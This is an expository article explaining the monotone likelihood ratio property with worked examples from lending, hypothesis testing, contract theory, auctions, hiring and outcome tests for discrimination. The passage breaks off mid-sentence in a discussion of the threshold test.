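# When two groups' risks satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, and what can then be inferred

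## What the monotone likelihood ratio property says about two groups' risks

Two probability distributions satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) when the ratio of one's density to the other's either never falls or never rises as the value increases. Statisticians have worked with the property since the 1950s, and economists often assume it when they model how people learn from signals. Researchers who study discrimination apply it to the risks of two social groups, such as Black and white loan applicants. There it means that one group's share of the people at each risk level either never falls or never rises as risk increases. Real groups need not satisfy this condition.

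### Risk, base rate, calibration and threshold

A bank has to decide on each loan application before it knows whether the applicant will repay, but it can estimate the probability of repayment from information such as income, savings and credit history. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) defines risk as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, given the information available when someone makes the decision. The outcome here is repayment, so an applicant with a high risk is a good prospect. If the bank tracked default instead, every risk r would become 1 − r. A likelihood ratio that increased with risk would then decrease, but the property would hold in exactly the same cases.

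A person's risk depends on the available information as well as on the person. A bank that buys better credit files will assign new risks to the same applicants, even though their eventual behaviour has not changed.

A group's risk distribution describes how the risks of its members are spread between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are only three levels of risk: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Four imaginary groups of applicants have these shares at each level:

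| Group | Share at risk 0.2 | Share at risk 0.5 | Share at risk 0.8 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Of 100 applicants from group A, 50 have a 0.2 chance of repaying, 30 have a 0.5 chance and 20 have a 0.8 chance, so we expect 10 + 15 + 16 = 41 to repay. The base rate is therefore the mean of the risk distribution.

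A bank works with a score, and a score can be wrong. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, distinguishes two standards. A score is calibrated for two groups if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in both. It is well-calibrated if that rate also equals the score, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 repay, whichever group they come from. This stricter standard, which many writers simply call "calibrated", makes sense only when the score is a probability. When a score meets it, the scores in each group add up to the number of members who have the outcome, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows. Calibration always concerns particular groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that any imperfect predictor would fail to be calibrated for a group made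 up of exactly the people it gets wrong. Risk as defined above automatically meets the stricter standard for A, B, C and D, provided that the bank's information includes each applicant's group.

The bank lends to anyone whose risk is at or above its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it lends to half of group A and 80 percent of group B. Different thresholds for different groups are a double standard, and a bank can apply one without meaning to. If its score is 0.1 too low for one group and accurate for the other, a single cutoff of 0.5 on the score requires a true risk of 0.6 from the first group and 0.5 from the second. For this reason, Gaebler and Goel judge discrimination by true risk, so they count this bank as discriminating.

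### The ratio across the three levels

The likelihood ratio of B to A is B's share at each level of risk divided by A's share at that level. The ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, which only rise, so A and B satisfy the MLRP. The ratios of A to B are 2.5, 1 and 0.4, which only fall, so the order of the groups doesn't affect whether the property holds.

The ratio of C to D is 1.33, then 0.5, then 1.33. The property fails because the ratio falls and then rises again. The two groups have the same base rate, so comparing their overall repayment rates would not reveal this failure.

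Real risks vary continuously, so the ratio becomes a ratio of densities. *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity* (Dümbgen and Mösching, 2023) gives a condition that covers discrete risks, continuous risks and mixtures of the two. It needs no division, so it still works when a share is zero. The ratio of B to A is rising if, for every pair of values x < y, A's share at y times B's share at x is no larger than A's share at x times B's share at y. For the lowest and highest risks in the table, these products are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the condition holds for that pair.

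Stochastic dominance is a weaker and more familiar way to compare two groups. One group dominates another if, at every cutoff, at least as large a share of its members have risks at or above that cutoff. Group B dominates group A, with 80 percent against 50 percent at 0.5 or higher, and 50 percent against 20 percent at 0.8 or higher. The MLRP implies stochastic dominance, which in turn implies that the dominating group's base rate is at least as high as the other's. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because D has the larger share at 0.5 or higher (70 percent against 60) and C has the larger share at 0.8 or higher (40 percent against 30).

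One group can also dominate another without the MLRP holding. Suppose a new group has shares of 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35. It has more people than D above both cutoffs, 90 percent against 70 and 35 percent against 30, but the ratio of its shares to D's rises from 0.33 to 1.38 and then falls to 1.17. When the bank lends to applicants at 0.5 or higher, 39 percent of the new group's borrowers are in the top level, against 43 percent of D's, so D's borrowers repay slightly more often even though the new group dominates D. Dümbgen and Mösching prove that the MLRP rules out every reversal of this kind. It is equivalent to dominance within every subset of values that contains members of both groups, including the values above a threshold, below it or between two thresholds.

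The same paper shows that the MLRP is only a partial order, so some pairs of distributions can't be ranked. In the table, A, D and B form a chain, because the ratios of D to A (0.6, 1.33, 1.5) and of B to D (0.67, 0.75, 1.67) both rise. Group C has no place in the chain, because neither its ratios to A (0.8, 0.67, 2) nor B's ratios to C (0.5, 1.5, 1.25) move in one direction. So the property can fail between groups whose base rates are far apart, as with B and C, as well as between groups whose base rates match. Dümbgen and Mösching give a continuous example of an unordered pair, two normal distributions with means 1 and 3 and variances 1 and 6. The ratio of the wider density to the narrower one grows without limit in both directions.

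### The same condition as a statement about who is at each risk

The ratio of densities is an awkward thing to picture. Bayes' rule turns it into a question about the mix of people at each risk. Pool the applicants from A and B, and let w be B's share of the pool. Write a(r) and b(r) for the shares (or densities) of the two groups at risk r. Then the probability that an applicant at risk r belongs to B is

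Pr(B | r) = w·b(r) / (w·b(r) + (1 − w)·a(r)).

Divide this by the probability that the applicant belongs to A, which has the same denominator, and the denominators cancel:

Pr(B | r) / (1 − Pr(B | r)) = (w / (1 − w)) × (b(r) / a(r)).

The left side is the odds of belonging to B, which rise exactly when Pr(B | r) rises. The right side is the likelihood ratio times a positive constant. So the likelihood ratio is monotone if and only if Pr(B | r) is monotone. Gaebler and Goel prove the equivalence the same way, and also prove it for distributions without densities.

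If A and B are the same size, w/(1 − w) is 1, so the odds of belonging to B are 0.4, 1 and 2.5 at risks 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. B therefore makes up 29, 50 and 71 percent of the applicants at those risks. B's share still rises with risk if the groups differ in size. If B supplied a tenth of all applicants, for example, its share would be 4, 10 and 22 percent. If C and D are the same size, C's share falls from 57 percent to 33 and then rises back to 57 as risk increases.

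An analyst can check this form of the property in data without estimating either density. They can sort people into bands by risk, compute one group's share of each band, and see whether that share changes direction as risk rises.

### The outcome version and the group version

The literature applies the MLRP to two different pairs of distributions, so readers can easily mistake a statement about one pair for a statement about the other. The outcome version compares the distributions for people who turn out to have the outcome and people who do not, which here means borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. The group version compares the distributions for two social groups.

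The outcome version holds automatically for a well-calibrated probability. Take any one group, with base rate p and density f(r) at risk r. At that risk a fraction r of the people repay, so the density of risk among those who repay is r·f(r)/p, and among those who do not it is (1 − r)·f(r)/(1 − p). The ratio of the first to the second is

(r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − p) / p).

The density f(r) cancels. The first factor always rises with r and the second is constant, so the ratio rises with r whatever the shape of the risk distribution. In group A, with a base rate of 0.41, the ratio is 0.36, 1.44 and 5.76 at the three risk levels. In both C and D it is 0.25, 1 and 4. The outcome version of the property therefore holds within C and within D, even though the group version fails between them.

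The outcome and group versions of the property both rely on the fact that, at any risk r, the likelihood ratio between two classes of people equals the odds of belonging to the first class, times a constant. When the classes are "repays" and "defaults", the probability of belonging to the first class at risk r is r by definition, so the ratio always rises with r. When the classes are social groups, the definition of risk doesn't constrain that probability. It could rise, fall or zigzag as r increases, so the group version is an empirical claim that can be false.

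The arithmetic requires a calibrated probability. For a raw score, even the outcome version, which compares people with and without the outcome, can fail. Tasche (2002), in *Remarks on the monotonicity of default probabilities*, studied the credit ratings that banks would need under the Basel II rules on bank capital. In one example, insolvent firms' scores cluster near zero while solvent firms' scores lie far out on either side, so the likelihood ratio of default to non-default rises as the score approaches zero from below and falls above zero. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove for both continuous and discrete scores that the likelihood ratio between people with and without the outcome never falls as the score rises if and only if the probability of the outcome never falls.

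A raw score of this sort is easy to fix. The analyst can replace each value with the outcome rate observed there, or merge neighbouring values whose rates are out of order. Gneiting and Vogel merge values in a toy set of twelve observations at seven score values. The outcome occurs in the only case at the second value, neither of the two at the third and one of the three at the fourth. Merging these values gives a single band with a rate of two in six, and the rates for the whole set then rise from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

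The group version has no such remedy. Sorting the three levels for C and D by their ratio, with 0.5 first, would make the ratio rise as required, but the levels would no longer be in order of risk. If the bank instead merges the 0.2 and 0.5 levels, the ratio of C to D does rise, from 0.86 to 1.33. But 30 percent of the C applicants in the merged band repay, against 37 percent of the D applicants, so the band no longer corresponds to a single risk, and a score built on it is no longer calibrated for both groups.

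### What makes the group version false

C and D differ in how much the bank can tell about their applicants. It can place 80 percent of C's applicants at one extreme of risk or the other, but only 60 percent of D's. The AUC, a common measure of how informative risks are, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher risk than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. It is 0.79 for C and 0.75 for D. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) generates hypothetical risk distributions from just the base rate and the AUC, and plots real distributions that differ considerably between groups. C and D have the same base rate, but the modest difference in their AUCs is enough for the property to fail.

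Gaebler and Goel therefore expect the property to hold when it is about equally difficult to make accurate decisions about members of each group. In their example of a case where it fails, loan officers find it easier to judge one group than the other, as with C and D. A single threshold for everyone then produces fewer loans and higher repayment for the group that is easier to judge, so a test for discrimination can give the wrong result.

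They also suggest that a failure of the property may itself be a reason for suspicion, because decision makers may be ignoring useful information to disguise discriminatory intent. Their example is redlining, in which lenders ignored key signs of individual creditworthiness to justify denying loans to racial minorities. In an extreme case, the bank would stop looking at the records of D's applicants and have to assign them all the group's average risk of 0.5. Only C's applicants would then have risks of 0.2 or 0.8, and most of the people at 0.5 would come from D. The property would fail even though neither group's repayment behaviour had changed.

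Camp notes that the group version of the property is difficult or impossible to verify for the true risks in many situations, because no one observes them, but that anyone who has a model's scores can verify it directly for those scores. A good model's scores should approximate the true risks, so checking the scores gives some evidence about the true risks, but only to the extent that the model is good.

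Without risk estimates, researchers may have to look for signs of unequal informativeness. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, compares the variance of reviewers' scores between two groups, within bands, and finds ratios of 1.01, 0.91 and 0.99 for its three divisions. By the study's index, its conclusions could flip only at ratios of 9.4 or more, but the index is a stylised yardstick, chosen in advance and not derived from a theorem. Two distributions with equal variances can still have a likelihood ratio that changes direction, so the comparison makes one cause of the property's failure unlikely but does not rule out others.

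## Theorems in statistics and economics that rest on the property

Most theorems that use the MLRP compare something other than social groups. Statisticians compare the distributions of one measurement under two hypotheses, and economists compare the distributions of a signal or a profit in two states of the world. Like researchers on discrimination, they need the property because one distribution can dominate another overall but no longer dominate it among the cases someone selects from each.

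### How much stronger the property is than dominance

The MLRP implies the hazard rate order, which in turn implies stochastic dominance (Kochar 1999), but neither converse holds.

Groups E and F, which later examples reuse, satisfy dominance but not the MLRP.

| Group | Share at risk 0.2 | Share at risk 0.5 | Share at risk 0.8 | Base rate | Mean risk at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
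| F | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

F is what E would become if a tenth of all its applicants moved up from 0.2 to 0.5. No one moves down, so F dominates E. But a bank with a threshold of 0.5 now accepts the applicants who moved, and they lower the average of its accepted pool because they are at the bottom of it. The ratio of F to E is 0.75, 1.33 and 1, so it rises and then falls.

Gaebler and Goel note in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that one distribution dominates another exactly when it gives at least as high an average for every quantity that never falls as risk rises. A bank that lent to everyone would therefore earn at least as much on average from F as from E, under any profit formula that rewards repayment. This is no longer guaranteed if the bank chooses among applicants.

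The hazard rate order restores the guarantee only for accepted applicants. A group's hazard rate at a risk level is its share at that level divided by its share at that level or above. If one group's hazard rate is no higher than another's at every level, the first group dominates among applicants above any threshold, but it may do worse among those below one. Suppose group A has shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at risk levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and group B has shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The hazard rates are 0.4, 0.67 and 1 for A and 0.4, 0.33 and 1 for B, so B is ahead in this order. But if the bank accepts only applicants at 0.8, the rejected applicants have a mean risk of 0.30 in B and 0.35 in A.

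Dümbgen and Mösching's result that only the MLRP protects the comparison after every kind of selection has a short proof in one direction. Select only the applicants whose risk is either x or y, with x below y. B dominates A among them if B has the larger fraction at y:

b(y) / (b(x) + b(y)) ≥ a(y) / (a(x) + a(y)).

Multiplying out gives a(x)·b(y) ≥ a(y)·b(x), the condition that defines the MLRP without division. So if B dominates A within every pair of values, the two groups already satisfy the property. E and F fail for the pair 0.5 and 0.8, because 50 percent of E's applicants at those two values are at 0.8, compared with only 43 percent of F's. Probabilists call dominance after every selection "uniform conditional stochastic order," and Whitt's *Multivariate monotone likelihood ratio and uniform conditional stochastic order* relates it to a version of the MLRP for several variables at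 once.

### Why one cutoff can be the best test

Suppose half of a bank's borrowers repay, and the bank wants to know whether a new way of choosing borrowers does better. It makes five loans by the new method and counts the repayments. The two distributions are those of this count under two possible repayment rates, only one of which is true.

| Repayments out of 5 | Probability if the rate is 0.5 | Likelihood ratio, rate 0.7 to 0.5 | Likelihood ratio, rate 0.9 to 0.5 |
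|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 5.38 | 18.90 |

The bank has to decide which counts will convince it that the new method is better. Adding a count to this list raises the chance of a false alarm by the probability in the second column. It also raises the chance of detecting a real improvement, and the likelihood ratio is this second increase divided by the first. It follows that, for a given false alarm rate, the test that detects a particular alternative most often adds the counts with the highest ratios first. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a founding result of hypothesis testing.

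Here the lemma yields the same best test for every alternative, although in general the best test differs from one alternative to another. One more repayment multiplies the likelihood ratio of rate p to rate 0.5 by p/(1 − p), which is 2.33 for a rate of 0.7, 9 for a rate of 0.9, and above 1 for every p above 0.5. The ratio therefore always rises with the count, so the best list of counts to act on always starts at 5 and works down. Where the list stops depends only on the false alarm rate, which the bank calculates from the 0.5 column alone. A bank that acts on four or five repayments has a false alarm rate of 19 percent. It detects a rate of 0.7 in 53 percent of cases and a rate of 0.9 in 92 percent, and no test with the same false alarm rate detects either more often. A bank that wants a false alarm rate of exactly 5 percent can act on every count of five and on a random 12 percent of counts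 of four.

Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, built a general theory on this observation. It covers any family of distributions in which the likelihood ratio between any two members is monotone in a single summary of the data, such as the normal, binomial and Poisson families. Earlier work had established the one-cutoff form for a narrower class. Without a monotone ratio, the best test can need more than one cutoff. For the pair of normal distributions with variances 1 and 6, the best test has two, with very low and very high values counting as evidence for the wider distribution.

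The bank in this example could calculate every probability. Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, study the harder case in which an analyst has only a sample from each of two unknown distributions. The analyst wants to decide whether the trade-off function, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections at each false alarm rate, lies above one benchmark everywhere or falls below a lower benchmark somewhere. Privacy auditors face this problem when they check whether an algorithm's output reveals too much about any one person's record.

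If the two distributions can be anything, the task is impossible at every sample size, except for extreme benchmarks. The worst-case false alarm rate and the worst-case miss rate add up to at least 1 for any test, and an analyst can reach that sum by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5 percent of the time. This is because the two distributions may differ on an irregular set of values that a sample is too small to reveal. Under the MLRP, the analyst has far fewer sets to search, because every best test flags all values on one side of a cutoff. The analyst can estimate the probabilities of all these one-sided sets at once. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the test that Shi and colleagues propose allows a margin of √(log(80)/(2n)) on each estimate, which is 0.047 for samples of 1,000 and 0.015 for samples of 10,000.

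Their guarantee against false alarms holds for every pair of distributions, and only their guarantee of detection requires the MLRP. An analyst who wrongly assumes the property may therefore miss a real difference, but the false alarm rate won't exceed the planned level. Similarly, the upper limit of the confidence band they give for the whole curve is always valid, but the lower limit is valid only under the MLRP. They also prove that no method could detect much smaller gaps than theirs does among pairs that satisfy the property.

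### When a higher signal is better news

Economists use the MLRP to describe what people learn from a signal. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a buyer who is unsure of a product's quality and sees a test result. Milgrom calls one result more favourable than another if it leads to beliefs that strictly dominate those the other leads to, whatever the buyer believed beforehand, unless the buyer was already certain. Higher results are always more favourable exactly when the distributions of results for any two levels of quality satisfy the strict MLRP, in which the ratio rises with every increase in the result.

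Suppose a product is either good or bad, and a test gives it a low, middle or high grade. Good products get these grades with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and bad ones with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. By Bayes' rule, a grade multiplies the buyer's odds that the product is good by the grade's probability for good products divided by its probability for bad ones, which is 0.25, 0.75 or 3. A buyer who starts at 50 percent ends at 20, 43 or 75 percent, and one who starts at 10 percent ends at 3, 8 or 25 percent. The buyer's prior belief affects the size of the three numbers but not their order.

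If bad products' grades instead follow distribution E and good products' grades follow F, good products still tend to get better grades, in the sense of dominance. But the likelihood ratios for low, middle and high grades are 0.75, 1.33 and 1, so a buyer who initially puts the chance that a product is good at 50 percent revises it to 43, 57 and 50 percent respectively, which makes a middle grade better evidence of quality than a high one.

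With more than two levels of quality, the proof takes one more step. For any cutoff in quality, the MLRP makes the odds of a level above it against a level below it higher after a better grade. Multiplying this inequality by the prior probabilities and adding it up over all such pairs shows that the odds of being above the cutoff are also higher. Since this holds at every cutoff, the beliefs after the better grade dominate those after the worse one. Conversely, if the ratio failed to rise between two grades for some pair of qualities, a buyer who thought only those two qualities were possible would not find the higher grade better news.

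Milgrom's first application, to share prices, needs the result to hold for every prior. Risk-averse investors value an extra dollar more when returns are poor, so the market price equals the expected return under a distorted distribution that gives bad outcomes more than their true weight. News that is favourable under every prior is also favourable when this distorted distribution is the prior, so it raises the price.

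The best-known application concerns a salesman who may hide facts about a product but can't lie, and whose commission rises with the amount sold. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman reveals everything that matters. The salesman could always reveal all the facts, so his report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. But a rational buyer can't be too optimistic on average, so he must always be exactly as optimistic as the full facts would make him. This argument doesn't use the MLRP.

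Milgrom uses the property for a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. Suppose a salesman has ten independent test results and the buyer can take in three. If the distributions of a single result for better and worse products satisfy the strict MLRP, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the three highest results and the buyer assumes that each of the other seven is no higher than the lowest of the three.

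### Pay that rewards evidence of effort

An employer can often see what a project earns but not how hard the worker tried. If the worker dislikes risk, steady pay would be cheapest, but steady pay gives no reason to work. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derives the rule that best balances the two considerations. For an employer who doesn't mind risk, pay w at output x satisfies

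1/u'(w) = λ + μ · f_e(x)/f(x).

Here u'(w) is the worker's marginal utility from pay, f(x) is the density of output at the intended effort, and f_e(x) is the rate at which that density changes as effort increases. The constant λ ensures that the worker accepts the job, and μ ensures that the worker makes the intended effort. The left side rises with pay because marginal utility falls as pay rises, and Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so pay is higher at one output than at another only if f_e/f is higher there. Milgrom proves that f_e/f rises with output at every level of effort exactly when the distributions of output under different levels of effort satisfy the MLRP. The property here therefore compares the distributions of one worker's output under more and less effort.

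Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks. The running time x is exponentially distributed, so f_e/f rises linearly with x. With the example's numbers, the best pay is (x/2 + 1/4)², so the repairman earns 1/16 if the machine breaks at once and 1/4 if it lasts the average time of 1/2. Because the repairman bears this risk, the best contract calls for only half the effort they would agree on if the employer could observe it.

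Pay need not rise with output. Suppose that a worker can slack off, with low, middle and high output in E's proportions (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3), or work hard, with output in F's (0.3, 0.4 and 0.3). With two levels of effort, f_e/f becomes 1 minus the ratio of the slacker's probability to the hard worker's, which is −0.33 for low output, 0.25 for middle and 0 for high. Let utility from pay be 2√w, so that 1/u'(w) is √w. If hard work lowers the worker's utility by 1.4 and another job would provide 18.6, then λ is 10 and μ is 12, and the best pay is 36 for low output, 169 for middle and 100 for high. A hard worker's average utility from this pay is 20, or 18.6 after subtracting the 1.4 for effort, and a slacker's is also 18.6. Pay is highest for middle output because it is the strongest evidence of effort. High output is equally likely either way, so the pay for it is what the worker would get without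 any incentive. The contract breaks down if workers can hide output, since a worker with high output would gain by passing it off as middle output.

In a starker example from Milgrom, profit is effort plus luck, where effort is at most 0.9 and luck is 0 or 1 with equal probability. More effort raises profit for any given luck. But a profit of 1.0 can only come from good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 can only come from bad luck and an effort of 0.1, so the employer may sensibly pay more when profit is 0.1 than when it is 1.0.

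Holmstrom acknowledges that calling output evidence of effort is slightly loose. An employer who has designed the contract can work out how much effort it will induce, so there is nothing left to infer from the output. He still thinks the interpretation matches how people reason in practice.

### Cutoffs in decisions, auctions and hiring

Good news in the sense of dominance doesn't always make people bolder. Bonanno (1988), in *Can Good News Lead to a More Pessimistic Choice of Action?*, gives an example in which it leads to an action that pays more in bad conditions and less in good ones. E and F can produce the same effect if we treat them as beliefs about low, middling and high demand. A firm can build a small factory that earns 0, 5 and 5 in the three cases, or a large one that earns −1, 1 and 11. Under E, the large factory earns 3.2 on average and the small one 3.0. When good news shifts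 the firm's beliefs to F, the averages become 3.4 and 3.5, so the firm builds the small factory. The news made middling demand more likely, and the large factory falls furthest behind the small one when demand is middling.

This can't happen if the new and old beliefs satisfy the MLRP. Let d(s) be the advantage of the bolder action in state s, and suppose it is negative up to some state and positive from there on. Let m(s) be the ratio of the new belief to the old, which rises with s, and let m* be its value where d changes sign. Below that point d is negative and m is at most m*, and above it d is positive and m is at least m*, so m(s)·d(s) is at least m*·d(s) in every state. Averaging over the old beliefs shows that the new expected advantage is at least m* times the old one, so if the bolder action was the better choice before the news, it still is. The economist Susan Athey proved general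 results of this kind in 2002.

It follows that decision makers who see a signal should use a cutoff. When the signal's distributions in any two states satisfy the MLRP, the beliefs after a higher signal and after a lower one satisfy it as well, so if a lower signal justifies the bolder action, every higher one does too. Karlin and Rubin prove a version for any number of ordered actions, such as refusing a loan, asking for more documents and granting it. For any rule, there is one that divides the signals into consecutive stretches, one for each action, and does at least as well in every state. The decision maker can therefore ignore all other rules without assuming any prior beliefs. *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications* (1976) has a stronger version for the strict MLRP, which shows how to replace any rule that isn't of this form with one that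 is strictly better for a whole class of losses at once.

In an auction the signal can be the behaviour of rivals. Suppose two oil companies bid for a tract that is worth 100 if it holds oil and nothing otherwise, with equal probability. Each has a private estimate that is right 80 percent of the time, so a company with a favourable estimate values the tract at 80. If only companies with favourable estimates bid seriously, and a coin toss settles ties, then winning makes it more likely that the rival had an unfavourable estimate, and the winner should value the tract at only 73. Milgrom derives this "winner's curse" for any number of bidders whose estimates satisfy the MLRP. The property here compares the estimates one bidder might make of a richer tract with those the same bidder might make of a poorer one. The curse is milder for a company that wins with a high bid, since rivals who bid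 less may still have had good estimates.

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, use a related condition called affiliation. For two bidders, it means that the distribution of one bidder's estimate when the other's is higher and its distribution when the other's is lower satisfy the MLRP. In the oil example, a company has a favourable estimate 68 percent of the time if its rival does and 32 percent of the time if its rival does not. Affiliation extends the condition to many variables at once.

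Hiring brings in two social groups, although the likelihood ratio still doesn't compare them. In Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, employers assign workers to an ordinary or a demanding job. They see each worker's group and a test result t between 0 and 1, but not whether the worker is qualified. The ratio φ(t) is the density of results among unqualified workers divided by the density among qualified ones. It never rises with t, and it is the same in both groups. If an employer believes that a fraction π of a group is qualified, the best rule is to give the demanding job to members of that group whose result satisfies

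r ≥ ((1 − π)/π) · φ(t),

where r is the gain from assigning a qualified worker divided by the loss from assigning an unqualified one. Because φ falls with t, the rule is a cutoff, and a lower π means a higher cutoff. If r is 1 and φ(t) is (1 − t)/t, for example, the cutoff is 1 − π. An employer who believes that half of one group and 30 percent of another are qualified will require 0.5 from one and 0.7 from the other.

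Coate and Loury show that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. Workers decide whether to become qualified by weighing the cost against the better chance of passing the cutoff. The φ above is consistent with densities of 2t for qualified workers and 2(1 − t) for unqualified ones. Qualifying then raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points at a cutoff of 0.5 and by 42 at a cutoff of 0.7. Suppose the demanding job is worth 1 to a worker, and that in each group 30 percent of workers can qualify at a cost of 0.42 or less and 50 percent at a cost of 0.5 or less. Then half of the group facing the 0.5 cutoff and 30 percent of the group facing the 0.7 cutoff will qualify, as the employer believed, although the groups started out identical.

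Requiring employers to assign both groups to the demanding job at the same rate may or may not break this pattern. An employer who still doubts a group's qualifications can comply by lowering the cutoff for that group so far that its members have little reason to become qualified. Tests for discrimination, by contrast, need the two groups' risk distributions to have a monotone likelihood ratio.

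## A theorem about tests for discrimination

Suppose an auditor knows that a bank lends to 50 percent of applicants from group A and 80 percent from group B, and that 62 percent of A's borrowers and 69 percent of B's repay. The auditor wants to find out whether the bank holds one group to a higher standard, but does not know any applicant's risk. Lending rates and repayment rates can each mislead on their own, but Gaebler and Goel proved that they are more reliable together if the two groups' risks satisfy the MLRP.

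### Discrimination as a double standard

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that people who discriminate act as if they were willing to pay for it. A bank that turns away good applicants from one group, for example, gives up the profit on those loans. Following Becker, Gaebler and Goel define discrimination as a difference in thresholds, so a bank discriminates against a group if it requires a higher probability of repayment from that group than from another.

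Under this definition, a bank may use group membership to estimate risk if members of one group default more often than other people with the same records, as long as it applies one threshold to everyone. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it can be illegal. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) note in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that the law generally bars US police officers from using race to decide whom to search, even if it would make searches more efficient. *Bias at the Borderline* raises a similar issue about peer review. Area chairs who correctly inferred a paper's quality from its authors' institutions would defeat the purpose of double-blind review, but outcome tests may not detect this, because the weakest papers they accepted from each group would be equally good.

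### The benchmark test and the standard outcome test

The benchmark test compares decision rates, so it suggests discrimination against A. But a single threshold of 0.5 would produce the same two rates, because more of B's applicants are good prospects.

Researchers usually try to fix this by comparing people who are alike in income, credit history and other relevant respects. The comparison still misleads if the bank saw something the researchers did not, a problem known as omitted-variable bias. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, give the example of evasive behaviour during a police stop. If evasiveness is a good sign that someone carries contraband, and is more common in one group, officers will search that group more often for a reason that is missing from the data.

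Adding more variables can cause the opposite error. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a legal case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971 because the diploma had little to do with job performance. Comparing only employees with the same education would have hidden the disparity at issue.

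Becker proposed the standard outcome test, which compares success rates. If a bank holds one group to a higher standard for loans, that group's borrowers should repay more often. The researcher does not need to know what information the bank had about applicants, because repayment reflects all of it.

Becker's reasoning applies to marginal applicants, who only just meet the threshold. If a lender uses one threshold for everyone, marginal applicants from every group repay at the same rate. But the success rate also includes borrowers far above the threshold, and one group may have more of them. This is the problem of inframarginality. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and 71 percent of the borrowers in one group repay compared with 64 percent in the other. Someone using the standard outcome test would wrongly conclude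 that the bank held the group with the 71 percent rate to a higher standard.

Simoiu and colleagues give an even simpler example about police searches. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, so they find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of Black drivers. The test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although the threshold is the same for both groups.

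### Earlier ways around inframarginality

*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, by Knowles, Persico and Todd, models how drivers respond to the police. If one type of driver carries drugs more often, officers search that type more, and those drivers then carry drugs less. This continues until unbiased officers are equally likely to find drugs on every type of driver. No driver is then far above the threshold, so the standard outcome test works. Black drivers made up 18 percent of motorists on a stretch of Maryland highway and 63 percent of those police searched, but searches of Black and white drivers succeeded equally often, so Knowles and colleagues found no evidence of prejudice.

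Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, pointed out that this requires that the police can observe every driver. Suppose that a driver who carries drugs gains 1 if not searched and loses 4 if searched. The driver gains on average by carrying drugs unless the chance of a search is above 20 percent. If the police notice only one driver in ten, they cannot deter this driver even by searching everyone they notice. Some drivers will therefore always carry drugs, and searches of a group with more of these drivers will succeed more often even if the police are unbiased. The Maryland data fitted prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour, depending on which kind of equilibrium Dharmapala and Ross assumed.

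Simoiu and colleagues instead estimated the thresholds, using what they call the threshold test. They assumed that the risks of each racial group in each police department follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, so with the threshold there are three unknowns for each group in each department, but only two rates, the search rate and the success rate. To reduce the number of unknowns, they assumed that each curve combines an effect of race with an effect of department. With 100 departments and three racial groups, for example, there would be 600 rates from which to estimate 204 parameters of the curves and 300 thresholds. Pierson and colleagues made the computation about a hundred times faster by using a different family of curves. Jung and colleagues object that the answers still depend partly on the assumed form of the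 model.

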